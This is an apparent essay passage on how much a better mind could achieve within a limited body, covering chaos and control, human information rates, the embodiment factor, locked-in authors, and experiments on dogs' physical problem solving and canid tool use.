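If an error of size e doubles every T days, it takes T log₂(E/e) days to reach size E. If errors double every two days, instruments ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by only 6.6 days, and instruments a hundred times as accurate by 13.3. Faster thinking doesn't help once the forecaster has used all the measurements, and quantum effects limit how accurate the measurements can be. Chaos may make some human behaviour unpredictable too, though nobody knows how much.

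However, an agent can often control a system that it cannot predict far ahead. A good pinball player can't foresee where the ball will be after ten bounces, so they try to keep it where the flippers can reach it. Chaos even helps, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect later. But the agent has to keep watching, and an opponent who reacts quickly can cancel the push.

Touchette and Lloyd calculated how much information a controller needs, using the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ), a simple formula ecologists use to model how an animal population changes from year to year. When r is 4, uncertainty about x doubles at each step on average, so predicting x twenty steps ahead requires measuring its starting value with about 20 more bits of precision than the forecast needs. Holding x near a target by making small changes to r takes only about one new bit at each step,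 for as long as the control continues.

A dog can chase a hare without knowing the hare's route in advance, as long as it notices each turn soon enough to follow. Chaos therefore seriously limits forecasting but limits action less, provided that the agent's senses keep up.

### How choices multiply

Suppose a dog chooses once a second from eight actions, such as stepping forward, turning left, biting, letting go and barking. Each choice carries three bits. In a minute the dog can produce any of 8⁶⁰ = 2¹⁸⁰ sequences, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. Nearly all of them are useless, so it matters how well the dog chooses.

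Dogs with the same jaws and paws could take very different amounts of time to open the same gate. If exactly one sequence of ten actions opens it, and a dog has eight actions to choose from at each step, there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences, about a billion. A dog that tried them at random, at ten seconds per sequence, would take about 340 years on average. A dog that could tell after each action whether it was the right one would need at most 80 actions, if mistakes did no harm. A dog that understood the latch would need ten.

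Counting possible sequences of actions can also overstate what intelligence is worth. The agent that can turn the dial by only 4 or 8 clicks has 3⁶⁰ sequences of sixty turns, but they all end in one of three places. Many of the dog's sequences also have the same result, and none of them would let it thread a needle. Intelligence is worth a lot where the results of different sequences vary in value and the good sequences are hard to find.

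Board games make this easier to measure. The first player at noughts and crosses chooses from nine moves (about 3.2 bits). In chess, White chooses from twenty first moves (4.3 bits), and a typical position later in the game offers about 30 (about 5 bits). So a chess move carries only slightly more information than a move in noughts and crosses. But a careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, because players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, while hardly anyone comes close to perfect play in chess.

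Chess organisations rate players with the Elo system. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half. A 400-point lead gives 10/11, or 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 100/101, or 0.99. A grandmaster with a rating of 2,500 should therefore score about 99 points in a hundred games against a decent club player with a rating of 1,700. In a game of 40 moves, each of them sends only about 200 bits, which is as much as 25 characters of ordinary computer text. Both see the whole board, so the grandmaster's advantage does not come from better senses or a faster channel.

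Skill can improve results in chess only up to a point. The strongest programs play far better than any person using the same legal moves, but they draw with each other so often that organisers start their games from unbalanced positions. Chess also rewards thinking because a chosen move is always carried out exactly, whereas a dog's paw often misses its target.

Michael Timothy Bennett has argued that the limits are more severe. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he treats an agent's body and machinery as fixing a vocabulary, the finite set of distinctions the agent can work with. He calls a policy, or rule for choosing what to do, "weak" if it leaves many possibilities open. He argues that the weakest policy that gives the right results on known cases is the most likely to work on new ones. He defines the utility of intelligence for a task as the gap between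 the weakest and strongest correct policies. If the gap is zero, a better learner cannot find a better policy.

This gives a clear meaning to the idea that a body can be a bottleneck, and shows why intelligence doesn't help anyone find meaning in random noise. Bennett's other example is that making a person more intelligent is unlikely to improve their driving, but he offers this as an intuition, without a calculation. Many drivers crash because they misjudge what someone else is about to do, so there seems to be some room for improvement. Bennett concludes that a general artificial intelligence would be safer and more limited than theorists have suggested. His proof establishes that an upper bound exists, but his conclusion also depends on how high it is.

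### Ten bits a second

People get by with very little output. Zheng and Meister consider a fast typist who produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister don't count how hard the typist strikes the keys, because that doesn't affect the text. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that you can think of the rate as the number of binary decisions a person makes in a second. Ten such decisions can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities.

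Zheng and Meister collected rates for many other activities, including these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
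| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Coupé and colleagues published the figure for speech in 2019. It is three times the figure for listening, even though people can follow speech. The two probably differ because Coupé and colleagues allowed only for how well one syllable predicts the next, while the estimate of one bit per character also allows for grammar and meaning, which make the words more predictable. Rates like these depend on what the researcher assumes the listener can already guess.

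A factor of four matters little to Zheng and Meister's argument, because they are trying to explain a factor of a hundred million. They estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, while the person acts on about ten bits a second.

An example with the Rubik's cube suggests that slow fingers are not the main reason for this. A champion looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded in about seven more. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or nearly 12 bits a second. If his hands had been the main limit, looking should have taken much less time than moving.

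Elon Musk has said that people have a bandwidth problem because communicating through their fingers is too slow, and he wants his company Neuralink to fix it with a high-bandwidth brain implant. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and that he could just use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit.

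The result is different for people who cannot use their hands or voice. Zheng and Meister mention one implant that decoded a patient's intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second. The output channel limited these patients, so widening it helped them a great deal.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects the gains from wider implants to shrink for much the same reason. More electrodes record more brain activity, and software can decode some of it, but the user still has to choose and confirm each message. A word active in someone's brain may be one they have decided not to say. Bypassing a damaged nerve and reducing errors can bring real improvements at first, but further progress depends increasingly on how fast the person thinks of and chooses what to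 express.

The figure itself has also drawn objections. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals for standing, walking or recovering from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang makes a related point about turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The choice of turn carries a few bits, but the total leaves out the complicated grip, muscle movements and corrections by touch. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so thought inside the head could still be faster.

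Sauerbrei's objection matters more for dogs than for typists, because running, balancing and catching are a large part of what dogs do well. A rate that counted only deliberate choices would miss most of this. Zheng and Meister found very little research on the rates of other species. They used published data on a tethered fly to calculate a rate of 0.62 bits a second for one dimension of its steering, and they suspect the rate is higher in free flight.

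Ten bits a second amounts to 576,000 bits in sixteen waking hours, or 72 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. People each producing about this much have built cities and landed on the Moon, although it took many of them working together over generations. Such a low rate therefore does not show that better choices would be worth little.

### Strong minds with narrow outputs

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has proposed a number for how cut off a mind is. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines the embodiment factor as

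embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth.

For a desktop computer of the time, Lawrence divides about 10 billion operations a second by about a billion bits a second and gets 10. For a person, he divides 10¹⁸ operations a second, a rough estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, by about 100 bits a second and gets 10¹⁶. With Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second, it would be 10¹⁷. Lawrence compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine in a car with tyres as narrow as a bicycle's.

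The computing estimate is very uncertain, and simulating a brain may take far more operations than the brain's useful thinking does. The embodiment factor also doesn't measure the return to intelligence. If a mind's computing power doubled and its channel stayed the same, the factor would double whether or not the mind achieved anything more.

Lawrence thinks that people use much of the extra power to decide what is worth communicating and to model one another, so that a small signal can mean a lot. He recounts a scene he heard from the playwright Beau Willimon. A man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa, goes to the kitchen and starts making her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises he knows that her mother has died. The sound carries very little information by itself, but she knows enough about him to understand it.

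The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking his left eyelid, one of the narrowest outputs any author has had. He was editor-in-chief of the magazine *Elle* when a stroke in December 1995 left him with locked-in syndrome, almost completely paralysed but mentally aware. Claude Mendibil read the alphabet aloud and wrote down each letter Bauby chose with a blink.

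By a common account, Bauby took about two minutes to produce an average word. Zheng and Meister assume five characters to a word and one bit to a character, which gives 5 bits in 120 seconds, or about 0.04 bits a second. A fast typist is 240 times faster. Even if Bauby was five times as quick as that account suggests, the typist would still be almost fifty times faster.

The alphabet that Mendibil read out began with E, S, A, R, I, N and T, the most common letters in French. By a rough calculation from French letter frequencies, this order reduces the number of letters the helper must read to reach the right one from about twelve to about seven. Efficient coding like this lets a person communicate faster with the same eyelid. Modern interfaces can improve on this. *Efficient human-machine control with asymmetric marginal reliability input devices* reports a test of an interface for unreliable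 switches, in which users achieved about 50–75% of the theoretical maximum rate.

Stephen Hawking could communicate faster than Bauby for most of his life. After an operation in 1985 took his voice, he used a hand switch to pick words on a screen at up to about 15 words a minute, or 1.25 bits a second calculated the same way. He finished *A Brief History of Time* like this. When his hand grew too weak, he used a cheek muscle instead, and his speed eventually fell to around a word a minute, or 0.08 bits a second.

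Both men show that very slow output can be worth a great deal if a capable mind produces it. Bauby's book has sold millions of copies. Random blinks would have produced nonsense at the same rate. It also helped that a book, like the computation in Bostrom's poodle scheme, doesn't have to be finished by a particular moment.

But Bauby had spent more than forty years learning through ordinary senses and using an ordinary body, and he was already a professional writer. Hawking worked out his most famous result, that black holes give off radiation, in the 1970s, when he could still speak. Both could still hear and see after they lost most of their movement, so they could take in much more information than they could express.

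Bauby also depended on helpers. Mendibil had to turn his blinks into text, and the book needed publishers and printers to reach many readers. His mind could do very little about his health, and he died within days of the book's publication.

A dog with a human mind would have a better output than Bauby's. It could walk, carry things and bark far more often than once every two minutes. If it knew how to spell, someone could read it the alphabet and wait for a bark at the right letter. But at first it wouldn't know how to spell, and nobody would suspect that its barking meant anything.

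## Experiments on physical problem solving in dogs

A dog may fail to get food because it lacks the grip needed or because it doesn't know where to grip. Experimenters can tell the two apart by setting problems that a dog could solve with an easy movement, such as pawing at a string or walking to a cup. If the dog still makes the wrong movement, its body did not cause the failure. The cause may be poor understanding, but it could also be distraction, impatience or lack of interest.

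### Strings

Osthaus, Lea and Slater (2004), in *Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) fail to show understanding of means-end connections*, gave 64 pet dogs a low box with transparent walls. A treat inside was wedged into a slit in a string, which ran out through a gap under the front wall to a wooden block. A dog could get the treat by pawing at the string or by pulling the block with its jaws.

Sixteen of the dogs had a single string, which at first ran straight out from the treat. With a little practice, they typically got the treat out in about two seconds. The experimenters then laid the string diagonally, with its free end off to one side. All the dogs still got the treat, but 13 of the 16 pawed at least once at the ground nearest the food, where there was no string. Pulling the diagonal string took the same paw movement as pulling the straight one, only in a different place.

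Another 24 dogs chose between two parallel strings, only one of which had a treat attached. When the strings were 10 or 20 centimetres apart, 22 of the dogs pulled the string with the treat first on more than half of their trials. But a dog could do this without understanding how strings work, by pulling whichever end was nearest the food.

A dog that always pulls the string end nearest the food will choose wrongly when the strings are crossed, because that end then belongs to the empty string. Over 20 trials, such a dog would score 0, a dog that guessed would average 10, and a dog that understood the connection between string and food would score 20. The twelve dogs tested averaged about 7.5. None scored above 10, and they did not improve with practice.

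The dogs had little reason to be careful, since each trial went on until they had the treat and a wrong first pull delayed them only a little. Osthaus and colleagues also acknowledge that the dogs may have known which string to pull but been unable to resist the nearer one, although the researchers saw no sign of such a conflict. Under either explanation, the dogs' bodies did not cause the errors, because every dog eventually pulled the right string.

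Riemer, Müller and colleagues later found some exceptions. They tested 34 border collies with four parallel strings, then gave the successful dogs harder layouts. A few dogs seem to have watched whether the food moved as they pulled, and switched strings if it didn't.

Osthaus and colleagues had thought that dogs might do badly with strings because they are poorly built for handling objects and have little need to do so in nature. This could well explain why dogs never evolved an understanding of strings. But it doesn't mean that their bodies are what holds them back now, because a dog that understood crossed strings could pull the right one with its paws.

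### Boards

In the support problem, one piece of food rests on a board that the animal can pull in, and another lies beside a second board, so pulling the second board brings nothing. In *Dogs learn to solve the support problem based on perceptual cues*, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) trained 37 border collies before the test to pull out a board with their paws, so all of them could make the movement. Unlike the dogs with the strings, they could pull out only one board per trial, and they got no food if they chose the wrong one.

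They chose correctly on 49.8% of their first ten trials, which is what guessing would give. Within 60 trials, 13 of the 37 learned to choose well. The experimenters then changed the layout to find out what these 13 had learned:

| Layout | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Original: one treat on a board, the other beside a board | 74.5% |
| Both treats touch a board, but only one is on top | 72.3% |
| Both boards have a hole, and one treat lies in its board's hole | 60.9% |
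| Both boards have a gap, which cuts one treat off from the dog's end | 41.7% |

The dogs did well when the right treat was the higher one, but did little better than chance, or worse, when both treats were at the same level. Müller and colleagues conclude that many of the dogs had probably learned to choose the treat on top of a board over the one lying lower down, without learning that a board carries whatever is on it.

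In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, dogs chose the right board from the start, but they had seen a treat on a board during training and could have learned to look for that arrangement. In the 2014 study, a screen hid the treat during training, and the dogs did not show this early success.

### Tubes

Some problems require almost no handling of objects. In one, an experimenter drops food into the top of a diagonal tube, and the animal has to find it in one of several cups below. A dog only has to walk to the cup at the tube's lower end.

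In *Can dogs defy gravity* (2003), Osthaus, Slater and Lea reported four experiments on where 56 dogs searched for dropped food. They concluded that dogs, like toddlers, expect food to fall straight down. Tecwyn and Buchsbaum re-examined the figures in *What Factors Really Influence Domestic Dogs’ (Canis familiaris) Search for an Item* (2018) and disagreed. In the main experiment, eight of 16 dogs first searched directly below the point where the food was dropped, not reliably more than the third or so expected from guessing. By the sixteenth trial, only two did so, and ten chose the right cup.

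Tecwyn and Buchsbaum then tested 112 dogs on seven versions of the task. The dogs did not show a lasting expectation that food falls straight down, and tended to start searching in the middle. They also did not use the tube to locate the food, even when they could hear the food rolling through it. They succeeded when the tube was transparent, so they were physically able to do the task and motivated to do it. They improved in a final version that removed the misleading options, but did not do reliably better than chance.

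The dogs could see the opaque tube, and although it hid the moving food, its path showed where the food must come out. A cleverer animal could have solved the problem with the same view. Two-year-old children have good hands, and they fail too. In the experiment that introduced the single diagonal tube, nine out of ten first searched directly below the drop, and they kept making the mistake even after seeing where the object had gone. Most children get it right by about four, by which age their understanding has changed much more than their hands.

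### Handles for animals without hands

In the trap-tube problem, which researchers originally gave to primates, an animal normally has to use a stick to push food out of one end of a transparent tube without pushing it into a trap on the way. A dog can't hold a stick precisely enough to do this. For their 2016 paper, *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving*, Müller, Riemer and colleagues therefore mounted the tube on a stand and put a handle at each end. Pulling one handle down tilted the tube so that the food rolled out, while pulling the other down made it roll into the trap.

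In one study, 25 border collies had up to 50 trials each, and none reached 60% correct in the last two sessions. The study also used a similar device with two tubes, one blocked by a barrier. Only one of 28 dogs scored above 60% by the end.

Giving a dog handles tests how much its body limits its success. A dog with only a stick would presumably get no food, but with handles it gets food about half the time by guessing. If it understood the trap, it would get food nearly every time. Both body and mind therefore limit the dog, but once it has the handles, only a better mind would help it much.

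Perhaps dogs understand objects poorly because they get little practice with them. Owners usually discourage dogs from trying to open doors and drawers, and without hands, dogs can't explore objects as children do. If so, the body would limit the mind indirectly, by limiting what it learns. The 2016 study tested this with three groups of border collies. One group received twelve toys, about one a month, that let the dogs see how things support, connect and fall. A second had toys that needed similar movements but hid how they worked, and a third had only ordinary balls, ropes and rubber toys.

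The dogs then took the problem-solving tests as young adults. The three groups did equally well on the support problem and on a task involving the size of a hidden ball, while the two tube problems were too hard for nearly all the dogs. The groups had only 14, 10 and 16 dogs, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Müller and colleagues also note that the toys looked quite different from the tests. Still, more than a year of relevant practice did not make these dogs noticeably better at new problems.

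### Latches, detours and what training shows

Lea and Osthaus's 2018 review describes a broad consensus that dogs show little or no insight into physical problems. In tests with strings, boards, tubes and latches on boxes, only a minority of dogs, or none, found the solution without training. Lea and Osthaus did some of these experiments themselves, but they also list results more favorable to dogs. For example, dogs did better when the strings hung vertically, and they are fairly good at opening simple containers.

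Latches can be physically harder for a dog to operate than strings, because some need a grip or a twist that paws can't manage. But dogs can open at least some latches, as Lloyd Morgan's terrier Tony did with the one on the gate.

Detour tasks don't require dogs to handle objects. A dog that sees food behind a fence often stays as close to the food as it can instead of walking away from it and round the end of the fence, much as Klee's dog Jasper stands crying at a curtain. Lea and Osthaus think attraction to a nearby reward also explains many of the failures in string-pulling tasks. They also note that dogs find it hard to give up a route that used to work. A dog can improve by watching a person walk round the fence, even though watching gives it no new physical ability.

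Training is a more general way to find out what a dog's body allows. Lea and Osthaus say that people can train dogs to do many tasks that dogs do not solve unaided, including using tools. In *Behavioural coordination of dogs in a cooperative problem-solving task*, for instance, dogs learned to pull in a platform by taking both ends of a rope in their mouths at once. The experimenters began with the ends twisted together and gradually moved them 5 centimetres apart.

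A trainer works out how to solve a problem and teaches the dog to carry out the solution with its jaws and paws. In the notation used earlier, whatever a trained dog can do is a lower limit on M(C), the best result possible with a dog's body. Trained dogs often do much better than untrained dogs, so untrained dogs can't be using their bodies nearly as well as possible. The trainer has to find a solution only once. A clever dog would have to find its own, but it could do so for any problem it met.

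These experiments are biased toward problems that a dog could physically solve, because researchers want to study its understanding, and it would be pointless to test that with objects it can't use, such as a needle and thread. The results show that a better mind would help with many tasks, but not what fraction these tasks make up of everything a clever dog might want to do.

Lea and Osthaus see no current case for considering dogs exceptional, even at using human behavior as a guide, which some other animals do as well or better. Their comparison with other species doesn't imply that dogs are near the limit of what their bodies allow. If anything, an ordinary mind is more likely to leave room for improvement.

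### Wolves and dogs with the same box

Wolves are the closest real example of a different mind in a dog's body. In *When Dogs Look Back* (2015), the animal behaviour researcher Monique Udell gave ten wolves, ten pet dogs and ten shelter dogs a closed container of food that they could open by pulling. The wolves opened it about 80% of the time and the dogs about 5%, whether the animal was alone or a familiar person stood by.

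The wolves' greater success does not necessarily mean that they are cleverer, because they also kept trying for longer and wolves usually have stronger jaws than dogs. When a person encouraged the dogs, they spent more time on the container but, according to *Assistance and Therapy Dogs Are Better Problem Solvers* (Carballo, Cavalli and colleagues, 2020), were not significantly more successful. Brubaker and Udell (2018) reported that, in a similar task, significantly more search and rescue dogs opened the container when encouraged, so motivation had been part of the obstacle for those dogs.

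Other comparisons also give a mixed picture:

- Range and Virányi (2014), in *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs*, let six-month-old wolves and dogs watch a trained dog open an apparatus. The wolves then opened it readily and the dogs failed.
- Marshall-Pescini, Basin and Range (2018), in *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves*, discuss a task in which two animals must pull a rope together. Wolves did much better than dogs, but mostly because one dog would keep away while the other was at the apparatus.
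- *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* mentions a follow-up study in which dogs were about as good as wolves at judging whether they needed a partner and at recruiting a person.
- On string problems, wolves have sometimes done better than dogs and sometimes not.

Lea and Osthaus found no evidence of substantial differences between the minds of dogs and wolves, apart from some disputed details of how dogs use human behaviour. If they are right, Udell's result is mainly evidence about the value of persistence rather than intelligence, since an animal that is physically and mentally capable of a task can still fail to get food because it gives up.

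Giving up can be sensible for a dog that lives with people, because someone may open the container for it. Osthaus and colleagues mention a similar case in grey parrots. Parrots without language training easily pulled up a treat on a string, while two that had learned to use words asked their trainers for it.

### Assistance dogs and family dogs

Comparing dogs with other dogs avoids most of the physical differences between dogs and wolves. Carballo and colleagues tested 90 dogs in three groups of 30, balanced for size, sex and breed. One group had no training certificates. Another had passed exams in hobbies such as obedience and agility. The third worked as assistance dogs for people with disabilities, or as therapy dogs.

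Each dog had two minutes with a wooden toy that hid food pellets under sliding covers. It could move the covers with its nose or a paw, and its owner could encourage it but not touch the toy. The average results, with pellets rounded to the nearest whole number, were:

| Dogs | Time turned towards the toy | Looks at owner | Pellets eaten | Most pellets eaten by one dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35% | 16 | 0 | 4 |
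| Trained as a hobby | 55% | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Assistance and therapy | 72% | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The researchers combined these and other measures into a single score for how much each dog relied on people instead of working at the toy. The dog's group accounted for about 27.5% of the variation in this score (a partial eta squared of 0.275), a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The score doesn't measure problem-solving skill alone.

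Persistence explains part of the difference. The working dogs spent about 86 of their 120 seconds facing the toy, and the untrained dogs about 42. But the working dogs got at least five times as many pellets in about twice the time, even allowing for rounding. They may have been more skilful, or dogs may need a while to discover that the covers slide, after which they get the pellets quickly.

We also can't tell how much difference the training made, because nobody tested the dogs beforehand and the organisations that train assistance dogs may have picked the bolder and more persistent ones. Carballo and colleagues add that working dogs are used to strangers and new places, and may have learned to take an owner's pointing as an order to do something with an object.

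Earlier studies reached different conclusions about the effects of training in general. In two studies by Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, trained dogs opened a feeding box more often than untrained ones. Topál and colleagues found in 1997 that obedience training made no difference, but that dogs living indoors as family members got less food from an apparatus than dogs kept outside as guards. When they could not solve a problem, water rescue dogs looked at people more than pet dogs did. Trainers reward water rescue dogs for looking at their handlers.

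Dogs with similar noses and paws got very different amounts of food from the same toy. The difference came from some mixture of what they had learned, how long they tried and what they expected people to do. The more successful dogs did not need better bodies, though only part of their advantage was intelligence.

### Are some dogs generally cleverer?

Ideally, the intelligence test would involve ranking dogs by ability and seeing what the more able ones gain. Dogs that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and researchers call the shared part of these abilities a general factor, or *g*.

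*A General Intelligence Factor in Dogs* (Arden and Adams, 2016) tested 68 border collies for general intelligence. The tasks were navigating four detours, following a pointing hand and choosing the larger of two amounts of food. A general factor accounted for 17% of the variation in scores, and narrower abilities, mood and chance accounted for the rest.

Researchers in Budapest led by Enikő Kubinyi later tested 129 family dogs aged 3 to 15 on seven tasks and again found a general factor. Dogs with higher scores were keener to explore new places and things, and scores tended to fall with age. But curiosity itself could raise a dog's scores, since a dog that isn't interested in a task will do badly at it.

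The border collies in the 2016 toy study fit this picture less well. Success with strings did not predict success with boards, although both involve pulling something to bring food closer. Dogs with more self-control did better in their early attempts at the boards but worse at the task about the size of a hidden ball. Müller and colleagues had expected self-control to help throughout. With so few dogs, the study could easily have missed a weak general factor, but it should have detected a strong one.

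In *Enhanced Selection of Assistance and Explosive Detection Dogs Using Cognitive Measures*, MacLean and Hare (2018) gave 25 tests to 164 assistance dogs and 222 detection dogs to see whether the scores predicted success in their jobs. Some of the tests helped to predict which dogs would succeed, but the useful tests differed by job. Attention to people mattered most for assistance dogs, while short-term memory and sensitivity to gestures such as pointing were better predictors for detection dogs.

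In a study published in 2017, Emily Bray and colleagues followed 98 puppies in a guide dog programme from birth to adulthood. About 70% of dogs that enter such training succeed. The dogs in the study that failed tended to be slower at a problem with several steps and to repeat actions that no longer worked. But they were also more restless when left alone and quicker to bark at a strange object, and had received more attention from their mothers on average.

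These results suggest that a better mind helps a dog do its job, even with an ordinary dog's body. But people designed these jobs for dogs as they are and decide what counts as success. A guide dog with a human mind might do the work very well, or might refuse to do it.

The larger difficulty is still the narrow range of ability among dogs. On the trap tube, for example, none of the 25 border collies did much better than guessing, although anyone who understood the trap could get the food nearly every time using the same two handles. Someone who looked only at the dogs' results might wrongly conclude that intelligence is useless for the task.

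## Reports of tool use by dogs, their wild relatives and a cow

In the experiments with handles, people designed the equipment and the dogs only had to use it. Outside the laboratory, an animal without hands has to find its own equipment and work out how to use it. If it can, its jaws and paws limit it less than they seem to. Reports of canids (the dog family, including wolves and dingoes) using tools this way are rare, and most describe only one animal each. Tool use by a cow in Austria is better documented, because researchers tested the cow repeatedly.

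### What counts as a tool

The usual definition comes from the book *Animal Tool Behavior*, which Benjamin Beck published in 1980 and revised with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup in 2011. Brooks and Yamamoto (2021), in *Dog Stick Chewing*, quote the revised version, under which an animal uses a tool if it meets four conditions:

- It uses an object outside its body that is loose, or attached but movable.
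- The object helps it change the form, position or condition of something else, of another animal or of itself.
- It holds and handles the object, either during use or beforehand.
- It is responsible for putting the object in the right position to work.

A bear that rubs its back on a tree does not meet the third condition because it never holds the tree. The last condition excludes most rope-pulling. When dogs pulled a treat out of a box by a string, the experimenters had already tied the string to the food and laid it out, so the dogs were not using a tool by this definition.

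Other definitions of a tool cover different objects. In 1970 Jane Goodall, who studied wild chimpanzees, described a tool as an extension of the mouth, beak, hand or claw for reaching an immediate goal. That fits a rope held in the jaws better than it fits a table. Tetsuro Matsuzawa's definition includes any detached object that serves a biologically useful goal. Robert St Amant and Thomas Horton's includes both objects that act mechanically on a target and objects that change the flow of information between an animal and its surroundings. Of these definitions, only theirs mentions information, so it most clearly allows for tools that extend the senses.

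Some researchers prefer a narrower category called tooling. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* counts only deliberate actions as tooling, and describes experiments suggesting that tooling is mentally demanding. Few inexperienced apes learned to steer food past traps with a stick, while apes that could use their fingers did better. A tool can therefore give an animal more ways to act while making a problem harder to understand.

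An animal can also get help from its surroundings without a tool. Behrendorff (2018), in *Clever girl?*, reported that a wild dingo on an Australian island used the waves on a beach to help it handle its prey. The waves were not tools by the usual definition, because the dingo couldn't hold them. The claim about limited bodies depends on whether an object lets an animal do something it could not do otherwise, and whether a cleverer animal would make more use of such objects.

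### Chewed sticks

Brooks and Yamamoto argued that scientists had overlooked a case of tool use that almost every dog owner has seen. A teething puppy often holds a loose stick between its front paws and chews it, perhaps to soothe its gums. The puppy seems to direct the pressure to particular teeth by moving the stick from one side of its mouth to the other. If chewing relieves pain or cleans the teeth, it changes the puppy's own condition and meets the definition of tool use. People in Asia, Africa and North America have traditionally chewed sticks to clean their teeth, and those sticks are generally considered tools.

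Brooks and Yamamoto considered other explanations for why dogs chew sticks. Dogs might chew them as a substitute for bones, but the sticks could still be tools if they helped the teeth. Dogs might simply be eating the wood, but they usually spit it out. Fidgeting seemed unlikely, because people fidget mostly when a task keeps them still. Play was harder to rule out, and Brooks and Yamamoto thought a dog could be playing and using a tool at once.

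Their argument that the stick is a tool depends largely on a benefit that nobody had measured, so they suggested ways to test for it. If chewing has this benefit, puppies should chew more at the stages of teething when their gums are most swollen, and chewing should reduce signs of pain. Dogs that often chew sticks should have healthier gums in old age, and dogs should chew more after eating food that clings to their teeth.

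Iotchev (2021), in a commentary also titled *Dog Stick Chewing*, objected that this definition would defeat the purpose of studying tool use. Researchers study it because, under strict criteria, it can reveal the upper limits of an animal's mind. Brooks and Yamamoto had proposed a spectrum that runs from inborn habits, through conditioned responses and trial and error, to a flexible understanding of how tools work. Iotchev replied that nobody could falsify this spectrum, because almost any movement could count as a precursor of tool use. He accepted flexibility about what a tool is, but not about the mental processes behind its use.

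In *Response*, Brooks and Yamamoto (2021) replied that they had removed nothing from the definition. Beck had explicitly left mental processes out, and the 2011 book lists as a myth the idea that tool use is intelligent. Brooks and Yamamoto also denied making any claim about ancestry. Their spectrum described how much thought lies behind different kinds of tool use, and they had tentatively placed stick chewing in the part for trial and error and inborn tendencies.

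Brooks and Yamamoto are right about the usual definition, but Iotchev has a point about what a case of tool use can show. Chewing a stick might make a puppy more comfortable, but it doesn't help the puppy reach or move anything, and discovering it probably takes little intelligence. Counting the species that use tools is therefore a poor way to find out how much intelligence is worth to them.

### Sterling's table

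Sterling, a dingo about 18 months old at a dingo centre in Melbourne, used a table to reach food that he could not reach from the ground. Smith, Appleby and Litchfield (2011) described him and another captive male in *Spontaneous tool-use*. Sterling had already taken name tags from a height of 1.7 metres, according to Australian Geographic's *Dingoes use tools to solve novel problems*.

Cameras then recorded him trying to get an envelope of food that was out of his reach. He dragged a plastic table from one end of his enclosure to the other, jumped onto it and leaned on the fence. AnimalWise's *Setting His Own Dinner Table* (2011) says he got the envelope on his second attempt.

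Scientific American's *Dingoes Ate My Nametag* reports that he had earlier rolled a metre-long barrel up against a two-metre fence, jumped onto it and gone over into another enclosure, apparently to join a female in the breeding season. Smith and colleagues add that he seemed to move objects to get a better view, which would mean he used them to extend his senses as well as his reach.

The other dingo, Teddy, opened a latched gate with his nose and swung it with his body weight, possibly to reach his mate. Australian Geographic indicates that he behaved differently when she was already in the enclosure with him, which suggests he was not just playing with the latch.

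Smith and colleagues called Sterling's behaviour spontaneous, meaning that nobody had trained him. But AnimalWise notes that the researchers relied on the centre's staff for his history, and that somebody might have rewarded him for similar behaviour when he was younger. He could also have learned by accident, since a young dingo that enjoys dragging furniture will sometimes leave it under something interesting and may remember the result.

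Sterling's use of both a table and a barrel suggests that he hadn't just memorised a single trick. A stronger test would be to put food in a new place each day, sometimes high and sometimes low. If he understood what the table was for, he should take it to the food only when the food was high.

Whichever way he learned it, he only had to tug the table with his jaws and jump, which many dogs could do. Artelle and Paquet (2025), in *Potential Tool Use by Wolves (Canis lupus)*, cite an account of a pet beagle that moved a chair to get food. So a dog that stares up at a worktop with a light chair nearby may be easily able to move the chair but not have thought of it.

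### The crab-trap wolf

Artelle and Paquet's own case comes from the territory of the Haíɫzaqv (Heiltsuk) Nation, on the coast of British Columbia. The Nation's environmental wardens, the Guardians, use baited traps to control invasive European green crabs. From 2023, something kept damaging the traps near the town of Bella Bella. People suspected bears and wolves, but also seals, sea lions and otters, because some of the traps stayed underwater even at low tide.

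The team set up cameras on 28 May 2024, and one filmed a wolf the next day. She came out of the water with a trap's buoy in her mouth, carried it up the beach and dropped it. Then she went back down, picked up the line and pulled it until the trap began to emerge. She went down again for a fresh grip and pulled the trap farther. She carried it into shallower water, worked at the bait cup through the netting, tore the netting open and ate the bait. The visit took three minutes.

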